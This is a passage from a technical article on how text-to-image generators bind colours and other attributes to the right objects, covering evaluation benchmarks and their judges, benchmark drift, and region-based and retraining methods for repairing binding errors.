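The largest version of DeepFloyd IF did best on the two-colour prompts in 2023, with 35% of its images correct, compared with 23% for Stable Diffusion XL and 17% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was much more likely than DeepFloyd IF to swap the two colours.

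GenEval tested its judge against 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images. The judge agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

### Judges that mix up colours

Painting the background grey was essential. Ghosh and colleagues measured the agreement between CLIP's colour judgements and people's, with and without this step, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

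| What CLIP saw | One coloured object | Two coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| The image cropped to the object | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| The whole image with the background grey | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| A crop with the background grey | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between people | 0.55 | 0.65 |

When CLIP was given the whole image, its judgements on two-colour prompts agreed with people's no better than chance. The tests with rearranged captions showed the same weakness. Painting out the other object leaves CLIP with only one object's colour to identify.

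Comparing the whole image with the whole prompt did surprisingly well in the same study, with a kappa of 0.47 on the two-colour prompts. But Ghosh and colleagues picked the cut-off score that worked best for each task, and many of the wrong images probably lacked an object. Even without colours in the prompt, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew both requested objects only 51% of the time. CLIP can detect a missing cup even if it can't match colours to objects, so this method would become less useful as generators left out fewer objects.

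T2I-CompBench, which Huang and colleagues later enlarged, scores images using a vision–language model's answers to questions about them, instead of a detector. An older method had a model caption the image and then compared the caption with the prompt, but a caption that mentions only a table, a chair and curtains can't be used to check whether the curtains are yellow. For "a green bench and a red car", Huang and colleagues ask a model called BLIP two separate questions, "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and multiply the probabilities of "yes". Two probabilities of 0.9 give a score of 0.81, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, so getting one object right doesn't make up for getting the other wrong.

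This method can also assess shapes and textures, and it isn't limited to the 80 kinds of object that GenEval's detector can recognise. However, the image given to BLIP still includes the bench when the question is about the car. If the bench is red and the car is green, BLIP may attribute the bench's colour to the car, a mistake that GenEval's grey background is designed to prevent.

A single question about the entire prompt is riskier still. VQAScore, a popular method of this kind, gives a vision–language model the image and a question about whether it shows the prompt, then uses the probability of "yes" as the score. For a long prompt, the model has to match every object with its own properties at once, which the generator may have failed to do. Separate questions make this easier, provided each one names the object as well as the property, because an image with the colours swapped would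 still pass "Is anything red?"

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on prompts with three to ten requirements. The table gives the probability that an image people marked correct scored higher than one they marked wrong, so random scoring would give 50%.

| Judge model | One question about the whole prompt | One question per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0% | 93.0% |
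| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 90.6% |

Asking about each requirement separately helped the oldest Qwen model most. It made GPT-4o a slightly worse judge, though Kamath and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the probabilities GPT-4o returns represent. A better judge evidently loses less by scoring the whole prompt at once, but its single score still doesn't show which requirement failed.

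### The audit of December 2025

A judge can also become outdated. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photos, and its original human study used images from 2023 or earlier. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human annotations of new GenEval images from eight generators, with three annotators per image. Six of the generators also produced images from rewritten prompts, which describe the same request in more detail. Many newer generators routinely rewrite prompts this way.

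| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval score, rewritten | Human score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 94.8% |
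| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 82.1% | 96.7% |

GenEval was accurate to within about three points for the two oldest generators, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on the original prompts was 17.7 points too low. It also ranked Gemini behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people ranked it first. At the time, papers often reported improvements of two or three points on GenEval as progress.

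Some of the judge's mistakes are easy to understand. In one of Bagel's images, the detector misclassified a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are usually in bathrooms or in people's hands. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table is also likely to fail, because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much for GenEval's position rule. Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap between a fixed judge and changing images "benchmark drift".

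With rewritten prompts, people gave FLUX.1 dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores between 94.8% and 96.7%. Each score comes from 553 images, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The scores cover all six tasks, but Gemini failed on only about 18 images in total. Even if all of those failures were on two-colour prompts, it got about 82 of the 100 two-colour prompts right, and it probably did much better, since counting and position are usually harder. Prompts with two coloured objects had therefore mostly stopped separating the leading generators. This fits the 93% that people gave FLUX.1 for colour binding in FineGRAIN.

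GenEval's original judge is still in use. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) reported a GenEval score of 0.747 for Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, while a Gemini judge found that its images met 95.3% of individual requirements. GenEval scores whole images rather than individual requirements, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if every GenEval prompt had four requirements, as the two-colour prompts do, independent errors at that rate would leave about 82% of images fully correct. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) includes GenEval only for comparison with older work, on the grounds that its rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences.

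### Up to ten requirements in one prompt

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder for generators without being much harder for the judge. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of requirements from three to ten. They call these requirements atoms. A template randomly combines words from a small vocabulary of 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), six spatial relations, three verbs, and the numbers two to seven. For example, "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five requirements (three, pink, pigs, jumping over, sheep), since the words "a" and "and" don't count.

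A GenEval 2 prompt has at most three kinds of object. If each has a number and an attribute, and two relations link them, the prompt has 11 requirements, so a prompt with ten omits only one. An example would be "Four green pigs to the left of six wooden cars behind two candles". It asks for 12 objects in three groups, and only two of its ten requirements, the colour and the material, test attribute binding.

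For scoring, Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA. The template that produces the prompt also produces one question per requirement, so no requirement goes unchecked. If pᵢ is the probability that the judge, Qwen3-VL, gives to the correct answer for requirement i, and the prompt has N requirements, an image gets two scores:

AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates per-requirement accuracy. The geometric mean (GM), which falls much further when one requirement fails, is meant to track whole-prompt accuracy. If the judge gives 0.98 to the apple, 0.98 to the cup, 0.95 to the red and 0.05 to the blue, AM is 0.74 and GM is 0.46. A person who required all four would give the image 0.

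GM therefore gives higher scores than a strict count of images that meet every requirement, especially for long prompts. An image that scores 0.98 on nine requirements and 0.05 on the tenth has a GM of 0.73, although it fails the specification. Gemini's average GM was 44.6 out of 100, but people found that only 31.0% of its images met the whole prompt.

Models seem able to judge single requirements even when a prompt has too many for them to draw correctly. In *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) tested models that can both draw images and answer questions about them. The models' drawing scores fell to nearly zero on the longest GenEval 2 prompts, but when shown correct images for the same prompts, the models still answered the questions well, with only a mild decline. This doesn't show that they understood the full prompt,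 because answering one question at a time is easier than drawing everything together.

Verbs are an exception. Averaged over FLUX.1 dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, the judge's score on verbs was 31.4, while people's was 65.0.

People also rated each generator's images for half of the GenEval 2 prompts, marking every requirement that an image met. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best. It met 85.3% of individual requirements, but only 35.8% of its images met every requirement in the prompt.

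### What independent errors would predict

A drop from 85.3% to 35.8% looks like a sign that requirements interfere with one another. Kamath and colleagues don't work out how large a drop to expect without any interference, but the calculation is simple. If an image meets each requirement with probability p, independently of the others, it meets k requirements with probability pᵏ. GenEval 2 has equal numbers of prompts at every level from three to ten, so the expected whole-prompt accuracy is

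(p³ + p⁴ + … + p¹⁰) / 8

For p = 0.853, this comes to 38.0%. The observed 35.8%, from 400 images, is within sampling error of that figure. A generator whose mistakes were unrelated to each other would show nearly all of the same drop, so a low whole-prompt score is not by itself evidence of interference.

The agreement is weaker when each level is checked separately. At ten requirements, p = 0.853 predicts 20%. Kamath and colleagues report human scores for each level on the original prompts, where Gemini met 84.4% of individual requirements and Qwen-Image 82.0%. The expected values in this table use those two figures, and each observed value comes from 50 images.

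| Requirements | Gemini, expected | Gemini, observed | Qwen-Image, expected | Qwen-Image, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% | 45% | 46% |
| 5 | 43% | 42% | 37% | 40% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% | 30% | 34% |
| 7 | 31% | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| 8 | 26% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 22% | 12% | 17% | 4% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 14% | 2% |

The simple model fits both generators well on prompts with up to six requirements. With seven or more, both score on average about ten percentage points lower than it predicts. Gemini got two of its 50 longest prompts right. If its true success rate were 18%, it would get two or fewer right about three times in a thousand.

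There are several ways for the assumption of independence to fail, and they don't all push in the same direction. Errors cluster, for one thing, since a missing object fails every requirement about it. Clustering makes whole-prompt accuracy higher than expected, because it concentrates the failures in fewer images. Two requirements that each hold 80% of the time would both hold 64% of the time if they were independent, but 80% of the time if they always failed together. The weaker generators show this pattern on the original prompts:

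| Generator | Single requirements met | Whole prompts met, expected | Whole prompts met, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 67.0% | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 30.5% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 35.8% | 31.0% |

Clustering can't explain why Gemini and Qwen-Image fall short on long prompts, since it would have helped them.

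Unequal difficulty does lower the expected score. People judged that Gemini met 99% of the requirements for objects, 91% for attributes and 87% for verbs, but only 70% for counts and 70% for positions. A prompt with ten requirements must include at least four counts or relations, because it doesn't have enough slots for other kinds. Multiplying Gemini's scores across a ten-requirement prompt with spatial relations gives 14% to 18%, depending on which slot is empty. That is a little below the simple prediction but well above 4%.

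The remaining possibility is that the same kind of requirement fails more often in a longer prompt. If errors are independent, accuracy on each requirement would have to fall to about 72% to give 4% accuracy on prompts with ten requirements. Interference between colours and materials could contribute to that fall. Kamath and colleagues report that many of the attribute errors occurred when different objects in a prompt had different attributes. But a long prompt may also include three groups of up to seven objects each, which leaves less room for each object and creates more chances to miscount.

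Counting lowers the success rate far more than attributes do. At Gemini's average rates, an image would have three correct attributes 76% of the time and three correct counts only 34%. A generator that never put an attribute on the wrong object would still fail most of the longest prompts.

### Isolating the binding errors

To find out how much binding contributes, we need to compare the same parts with and without competing properties. GenEval's tasks allow a rough version of this comparison, because they include two objects without colours and one object with a colour. If adding a second colour caused no extra trouble, the share of correct two-colour images should be about

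(share with both objects) × (share with the right colour on one object)²

The first four rows of the table use GenEval scores from Ghosh and colleagues, and the others use scores from *Mage-Flow* (2026). The expected values come from applying the formula to those scores.

| Generator | Two objects | One coloured object | Two coloured objects, expected | Two coloured objects, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
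| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 76% | 22% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 85% | 37% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 85% | 53% | 23% |
| DeepFloyd IF, largest version | 74% | 81% | 49% | 35% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 81% | 79% | 51% | 45% |
| Qwen-Image | 92% | 88% | 71% | 77% |
| GPT Image 1 | 92% | 92% | 78% | 61% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 96% | 84% | 68% | 65% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 99% | 93% | 86% | 78% |

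Stable Diffusion XL could draw two objects and could colour one, but it lost 30 points when it had to do both. That drop is much better evidence of a binding problem than its 23% score alone. Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's newer generators, loses only three points, and Qwen-Image loses none. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 still loses 17. However, all these scores come from GenEval's detector and CLIP, which the audit found unreliable for newer generators, so people would have to check whether GPT Image 1 really mixes up the colours.

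The comparison also leaves out a condition. Colouring two objects might be harder than colouring one even when both should be the same colour. A cleaner test would use four prompts:

- **Nothing to swap:** "a red apple and a red cup", and "a blue apple and a blue cup".
- **Competing colours:** "a red apple and a blue cup", and "a blue apple and a red cup".

Both pairs of prompts contain the same four coloured objects, so trouble with blue apples would affect a generator equally on both. Each prompt also has two objects and four requirements. If the generator does worse when the colours compete, the competition is probably the cause. Recording which wrong colour appears would strengthen the evidence for this, as it did in the experiments on illusory conjunctions.

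The same design would work for GenEval 2 prompts with ten requirements. Researchers could keep a prompt's objects, numbers and relations and change only whether its attributes match or differ. If the gap in scores between the two versions widened from three requirements to ten, interference would be growing with the length of the prompt. If the gap stayed the same while both scores fell, something else, such as counting, would be causing the drop.

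### GenEval 2 scores in 2026

Generators have improved since the audit. These are some GM scores from September to November 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) for comparison. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the score for Nano Banana 2. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the score after further training.

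| System | GM |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 29.0 to 32.6 |
| Nano Banana | 44.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 after further training | 49.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 63.4 |
| *EvoGen-Harness*, an agentic system | 70.9 |
| GenRevisit, an agent using Qwen-Image-2512 | 84.3 |

The range of scores for Qwen-Image-2512 comes from three papers that tested it without further training. Training a generator on feedback about its own failures can add many points, but the higher benchmark score then needs to be checked with a separate evaluation.

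Nano Banana 2 gained nearly 19 points over its predecessor while drawing each image in one pass. To see where the gain came from, we need judge scores for both models. The table in which Wang and colleagues list them gives Nano Banana's human ratings by skill, which makes Nano Banana 2 look much worse at verbs (56.1 against 86.7). *EvoGen-Harness* (2026) gives Nano Banana's scores from the automatic judge, and with those, the newer model is better at every skill except objects, where both score 97:

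| Skill | Nano Banana | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| Counts | 68.3 | 76.4 |
| Positions | 70.4 | 83.7 |
| Verbs | 45.3 | 56.1 |

Attributes are now the smallest of these four problems. Nano Banana 2 still gets almost a quarter of the counts wrong, and some of its apparent errors on verbs may be the judge's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' GenRevisit reaches 84.3 by drawing or editing up to five images per prompt, and it uses 2.6 on average. After each attempt, it receives the judge's verdict on every requirement and chooses which earlier image to work on. At the end, it submits the image with the highest GM. This is a sensible way to meet a long specification because the agent can repair one requirement at a time. But it selects images by the same kind of score that the benchmark reports, so it will tend to keep any image that the judge wrongly accepts. The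 84.3 therefore isn't comparable with Nano Banana 2's single-attempt score, and human ratings would probably be lower.

The choice of judge matters even without such selection. Li and colleagues scored Qwen-Image-2512 on half of the GenEval 2 prompts with two judges. It scored 33.9 with the official judge and 50.4 with InternVL3.5, a vision–language model from a different family. The difference is almost as large as the one between Nano Banana and Nano Banana 2. Both judges ranked the same trained version of the generator first, so they may be more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring how often an image is right. As the leading systems approach the maximum score on GenEval 2, harder tests such as *GenOlympiad* (2026) will face the same difficulty of finding a judge that is accurate enough.

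## Two kinds of repair: assigning regions to objects, and retraining

Several methods decide where each object will go before drawing starts, then give each region only the words that describe its object. If "red" describes a different object, the cup is unlikely to come out red because its region never receives that word. Other researchers retrain the generator to keep colours and objects together without assigned regions.

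### Boxes from a language model

Lian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-grounded Diffusion*, divide the work between a language model, which plans the picture, and Stable Diffusion, which draws it. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the process would run as follows:

1. The language model writes a captioned box for each object, such as "a red apple" at [60, 230, 170, 170] and "a blue cup" at [300, 200, 150, 200]. These invented numbers give the left edge, top edge, width and height in a picture 512 pixels square. It also writes a background caption, such as "a kitchen table".
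2. Stable Diffusion draws the apple alone, from the prompt "a kitchen table with a red apple", and then the cup alone. Both drawings start from the same noise, so that their lighting and viewpoint match.
3. During each drawing, the method adjusts the unfinished image to reduce E = −(attention inside the box) + 4 × (attention outside it), where both terms average the highest weights for the caption's words. This pulls the object into its box.
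4. The method cuts out both objects and pastes them into a shared picture during the early steps, which determine where things go. The later steps run freely, so that the parts blend.

When Stable Diffusion draws the cup alone, its prompt doesn't contain "red", so the text encoder can't mix red into its encoding of "cup". People using serial attention also handle one object at a time, but they do it to find out which colour goes with which shape, whereas the planner gets that from the prompt.

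Lian and colleagues tested attribute binding on 100 prompts, with an object detector as the judge. The language model's plans were right every time, but the images were not. They also gave the same planner's boxes to other methods:

| How the boxes became an image | Attributes right |
|---|---|
| No boxes, plain Stable Diffusion | 52% |
| Backward Guidance | 36% |
| MultiDiffusion | 42% |
| BoxDiff | 55% |
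| GLIGEN, a generator trained with boxes | 57% |
| Lian and colleagues' method | 65% |
| Lian and colleagues' method with GLIGEN | 69% |
| The same, with boxes from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 | 79% |

Two of the methods did worse than Stable Diffusion did without boxes, so a correct plan doesn't guarantee even an average picture. Since GPT-3.5's plans already paired every attribute correctly, GPT-4 could have helped only by choosing better sizes and positions. But with 100 prompts, a ten-point difference could be due to chance.

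### Blocking exchange between regions

Boxes may not be enough, partly because image regions also take information from one another through an operation called self-attention. In *Be Yourself*, Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for a crab and a frog, and found that the part of the image forming one animal's leg attended to the other animal's leg. Both came out with a crab's colouring and a frog's toe pads.

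Similar objects are most at risk because their regions produce similar queries, which draw on the same words and the same parts of the image. A kitten and a puppy had similar queries in every layer that Dahary and colleagues examined. A lizard and a fruit had similar queries only in the highest-resolution layer, because their textures looked alike, but that was enough for one to affect the other.

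Their method, Bounded Attention, takes a box for each object and adds a mask M to the attention scores:

A = softmax(QKᵀ + M)

M is 0 where a region may attend and −∞ where it may not, so the cup's region can't attend to the word "red" or to the half-formed apple. Focused cross-attention uses the same kind of mask but blocks only attention to words. Dahary and colleagues argue that blocking one route is not enough, because leakage through the words and leakage through the image reinforce each other.

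Even so, Bounded Attention did no better than plain Stable Diffusion on distant colours in Shomer Chai and colleagues' strict test, and about a fifth of its objects had the other object's colour. The most likely explanation is that a mask can't remove red that the text encoder has already mixed into its encoding of "cup". Lian and colleagues' method avoids this at first by encoding each phrase separately.

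In generators with joint attention, the text vectors also change as the image forms, so there are more connections to control. *Layer-wise Instance Binding for Regional and Occlusion Control in Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) updates one chosen set of positions at a time and specifies which other positions they can attend to. *CoBind* (2026) gives each entity its own area in the middle steps and suppresses that entity's attributes on competing entities, then relaxes these constraints in the late steps.

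### Left and right halves from a grammar parse

*CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a current method of this kind that uses combinatory categorial grammar and needs neither a language model to plan the picture nor boxes from the user. The grammar gives every word a category that specifies what it combines with. "Cup" is a noun (N), and "blue" is N/N, which means it takes a noun on its right and forms a larger noun. A parse of the prompt therefore records directly that "blue" belongs to "cup".

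When "and" joins two phrases that each describe an object, the method assigns the first to the left half of the picture and the second to the right. It does this in three ways:

- **Positional prefix.** The text encoder receives "On the left side, a red apple. On the right side, a blue cup." followed by the original prompt.
- **Region loss.** For each noun and its modifiers, the method computes −log of the share of the word's attention that falls on its own side, and adjusts the image to reduce the average. A word with half its attention on the correct side contributes 0.69, and one with 95% contributes 0.05.
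- **Stronger guidance.** If the prompt contains words for colour, shape, size or material, the method makes larger adjustments to the image.

Yamaki and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP's text encoder, and on Sana, a newer generator that uses the language model Gemma 2 as its text encoder. On T2I-CompBench, the colour score rose from 0.38 to 0.74 for Stable Diffusion and from 0.68 to 0.81 for Sana. Much of that gain doesn't depend on regions, since SynGen, which only aligns each colour's attention map with its noun's, reached 0.71 and 0.80. On Sana, the difference between the two methods is not statistically significant.

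Removing one component at a time had different effects on the two generators. The table shows the fall in score.

| Generator and property | Without stronger guidance | Without positional prefix | Without region loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, colour | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Stable Diffusion, shape | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Stable Diffusion, texture | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Sana, colour | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.006 |
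| Sana, shape | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.002 |
| Sana, texture | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

The prefix improved colour binding three times as much on Sana as on Stable Diffusion, while the region loss made no significant difference on Sana. Yamaki and colleagues attribute this to the text encoders. Gemma can represent an instruction like "on the left side, a red apple", so the image network receives the assignment of objects to regions through the text. CLIP represents such instructions poorly, so the method has to impose the assignment on the attention maps.

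This is plausible, but Sana also has a different image network, and the method guides all 20 of Sana's steps but only the first 25 of Stable Diffusion's 50. The prefix also repeats both phrases, which might help even without the positions.

A second experiment supports the explanation. "The boy looks at the girl with a telescope" is ambiguous about who has the telescope. The user chooses a reading, and the method rewrites the sentence to match, for example as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at." It also guides the telescope to the same side of the image as its owner. The share of images that GPT-6 Astra judged to show the intended owner rose from 64% to 83% on Sana and from 63% to 75% on Stable Diffusion. Without the rewriting, the share was 18 points lower on Sana but only four points lower on Stable Diffusion, where the drop was not significant. The rewritten sentences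 for the two readings differ mainly in word order, which CLIP handles badly.

### What regions can't settle

CCG Diffusion assigns objects to the left and right halves of the image only when the prompt joins two described objects with "and" and doesn't also give a count or a position, so it would not do this for "three red apples to the left of a blue cup". When it does assign halves, it puts the first object on the left whether or not the user wants it there. On T2I-CompBench's complex prompts, it scored 0.347 with Stable Diffusion, barely above the 0.342 of the method it extends. It also takes 3.9 seconds per image instead of 1.8.

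Assigning each object its own region works well when the objects don't overlap. In "a red apple in a blue cup", the apple's box lies partly inside the cup's, so a rule that reserves each pixel for one object would need a way to divide the overlap between them.

When one object acts on another, assigning it a region does little to specify what it is doing. *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) tested prompts that reverse a familiar scene, such as "mouse chasing cat". A judge model scored how well each image matched the prompt and how well it matched the familiar version, "cat chasing mouse". The bias is the second score minus the first, so a positive value means the image looks more like the wrong scene.

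RPG, which plans a region for each object, reduced the bias of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) from 23.1 points to 16.7. The bias fell from 12.1 to 8.9 on questions about where the animals were, but barely changed, from 8.3 to 8.5, on questions about their faces, including where they were looking. A region plan can put the mouse behind the cat without making the cat look frightened.

Planners can also produce a layout that the generator interprets differently than intended. In one of Lian and colleagues' examples, the boxes for apples on a table suited a view from above, but the generator drew the table from the side, so the apples were not on it.

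Generators also often fail to place objects in their assigned boxes. Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan (2026), in *Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation*, tested five layout methods and plain Stable Diffusion on prompts with up to four objects. All of them got worse as the number of objects rose, and placement accounted for more of the lost score than content did. This is partly because the placement score measures how closely each object's outline fits its box, so a correct blue cup slightly to one side loses points. All the methods build on early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the results may not apply to newer generators.

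Training with boxes may not help with unfamiliar arrangements either. Good results on familiar layouts had not settled the question, so Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Benchmark and Iterative Inpainting for Layout-Guided Image Generation*, built a test that varies the number, position, size and shape of objects.

### Better captions and text encoders

A generator can learn to pair colours with objects only if its training captions mention both. If a photo of a blue cup is captioned only "breakfast", the caption doesn't connect the word "blue" with the cup. To address this, OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 (2023) on detailed captions that a model wrote for the training images.

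DALL-E 3 scores 45% and SDXL 19% on GenEval's prompts with two coloured objects, according to results collected in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). We can estimate how much of this is due to binding with the rough formula from the last section. Based on how well each model draws two objects and colours one, it predicts 60% for DALL-E 3 and 49% for SDXL, so DALL-E 3 falls short by 15 points and SDXL by 30. The models differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the captions. The bias towards familiar scenes also remained, at 16.0 points for DALL-E 3 in Malakouti and Kovashka's test.

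Another approach is to replace or supplement CLIP with a language model. ELLA (2024) connects one to an existing diffusion model. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it scores 0.73 for colour on T2I-CompBench, while SDXL scores 0.59. Newer generators like Sana are built around a language model from the start. Using a language model helps but doesn't solve the problem. When Yamaki and colleagues prompted Sana for a blue banana and a green vase, it generated a yellow banana and a blue vase.

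### Training on swapped captions

CLIP's training rarely included a caption with the colours swapped. Liu and colleagues' method, BiDPO, supplies such captions to an image generator. They generate images with FLUX.1 dev, have a vision–language model describe the objects, and then change a detail in both the description and the image. If an image contains exactly two objects, such as a red apple and a blue cup, they add three more wrong captions: "a blue apple and a red cup", "a red apple and a red cup" and "a blue apple and a blue cup".

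During training, the generator predicts the noise in an image x under a correct caption c⁺ and a wrong caption c⁻. Let Δ(x, c) be its prediction error minus the error of the original, untrained model. The loss is

L = −log σ( k [Δ(x, c⁻) − Δ(x, c⁺)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and k is a positive scaling factor. The loss falls when the correct caption becomes more useful for predicting the noise, or when the wrong one becomes less useful. The edited image then goes through the same procedure with the two captions exchanged. Errors inside the boxes of the edited objects count twice as much as errors elsewhere.

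Liu and colleagues compared several versions of this training on SDXL:

| Training | Colour, T2I-CompBench | Two coloured objects, GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.59 | 20% |
| Preferences between images only | 0.67 | 23% |
| Preferences between captions only | 0.23 | 2% |
| Both | 0.77 | 23% |
| Both, with extra weight on edited regions | 0.79 | 23% |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought no improvement, so the gain came from contrasting right and wrong image-caption pairs. Contrasting captions alone ruined the generator, probably because it could reduce the loss just by performing worse with the wrong captions. When the edited images are included, each of those captions is also the right one for some image. The extra weight on regions helped only a little.

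The larger puzzle is why colour improved much more on one benchmark than on the other. After training, SDXL drew both objects in 87% of GenEval's two-object images, up from 68%, and coloured single objects correctly 90% of the time, up from 85%. By the same rough formula, its expected score on two coloured objects rose from 49% to 70%. Its actual score rose only from 19% to 23%, so training hardly improved its ability to combine the two skills.

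T2I-CompBench's judge may have missed this, because it scores the whole image and may count blue on the apple as blue on the cup. It also gives higher scores when fewer objects are missing. The training data also included 5,600 captions from T2I-CompBench. Liu and colleagues describe these as test captions in one place and training captions in another, but 5,600 is the size of the benchmark's training set. Even if no test prompts were included, the generator was trained on prompts in the same style. GenEval's judge also has faults, so settling the matter would require human ratings.

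On GenEval 2, SDXL's average score for single requirements rose from 50.1 to 56.7, and its geometric mean from 9.1 to 10.9. Liu and colleagues also report large gains for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on long prompts, such as from 0% to 14.2% with seven requirements. But the "before" and "after" scores probably come from different scoring methods. The "before" scores average 14.0%, the same as in Kamath and colleagues' human ratings, and are all multiples of 2%, as expected with 50 images per level. The "after" scores don't fit this pattern. A large gain on long prompts is also surprising because the training images for colour, shape and texture contained at most two objects.

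### Rewards from the benchmark itself

Reinforcement learning goes further by rewarding a generator directly for high scores. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, treats each denoising step as an action, so training can make the steps that led to a high-scoring image more likely. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) applies this method to Stable Diffusion 2, and its rewards include T2I-CompBench's scores for colour, shape and texture.

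A higher score on the same benchmark is then weak evidence of better binding. If the judge mistakes purple cups for blue ones, training won't discourage the generator from drawing purple cups when the prompt asks for blue ones. Using a different judge helps somewhat, but two vision–language models may share a weakness, and the generator could still do well only on the kinds of prompts it was trained on.

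### Combinations missing from the training data

Experiments with simple shapes can properly test new combinations because the researchers know exactly what is in the training data. Malakouti and Kovashka describe a study by Okawa and colleagues (2023), who trained diffusion models on objects that varied in colour, size and shape. The models could produce new combinations if these were structurally similar to the training examples. For example, a blue apple differs from a red apple only in colour and from a blue cup only in shape, so training on both should help a model produce it.

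Okawa and colleagues titled their paper *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. If success on a new combination is the product of separate abilities to control colour, size and shape, it stays low until all three are good. At 50% each, the product is 12.5%, and at 90% each it is 73%. A model could therefore seem unable to combine features when it is still learning to control each one. Uselis and colleagues' encoders also learned to recognise new combinations, but only after training on a large share of the possible objects.

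Ordinary training data is less evenly distributed. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) treats a relation like "chasing" as having two roles, the chaser and the chased. If the chaser in the data is nearly always a cat and the chased a mouse, a model can draw a cat chasing a mouse correctly without learning the roles.

Malakouti and Kovashka argue that rarity only partly explains these failures. Generators that fail on "mouse chasing cat" can succeed on "mouse chasing boy", which is also rare. The difference is that the reverse of the first prompt, "cat chasing mouse", is very common. The failure is therefore more like prior override than interference between two animals.

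Their remedy, ReBind, fine-tunes SDXL without using images of the target scene. For "mouse chasing cat", a language model suggests scenes that keep one animal in its role, such as "mouse chasing boy" and "girl chasing cat". DALL-E 3 draws these scenes, and Malakouti and Kovashka fine-tune SDXL on the images that show the roles correctly. SDXL's bias fell from 23.1 to 7.9 points, and people preferred the fine-tuned model's images in 69% of comparisons and the original model's in 22%.

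| Generator | Match with "mouse chasing cat" and similar prompts | Match with the reversed prompts | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 56.6 | 79.7 | 23.1 |
| SDXL after ReBind | 57.9 | 65.8 | 7.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the images looking less like the wrong scene. They looked barely more like the right one, and on average still matched the reversed prompt better. Malakouti and Kovashka also chose the training scenes to suit the test scenes, so the results don't show that SDXL learned to handle roles in general.

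### Supplying the pairing or learning it

Region methods pair attributes with objects outside the image model, in a plan that a person can inspect before or after the image is drawn. When the apples in one image were not on the table, Lian and colleagues asked the language model for a side view and more suitable sizes, and the next image was correct. Retraining produces no plan to inspect, but it doesn't make each image take longer to generate. Liu and colleagues trained their model in 13 hours on four graphics processors, not counting the work of creating the data.

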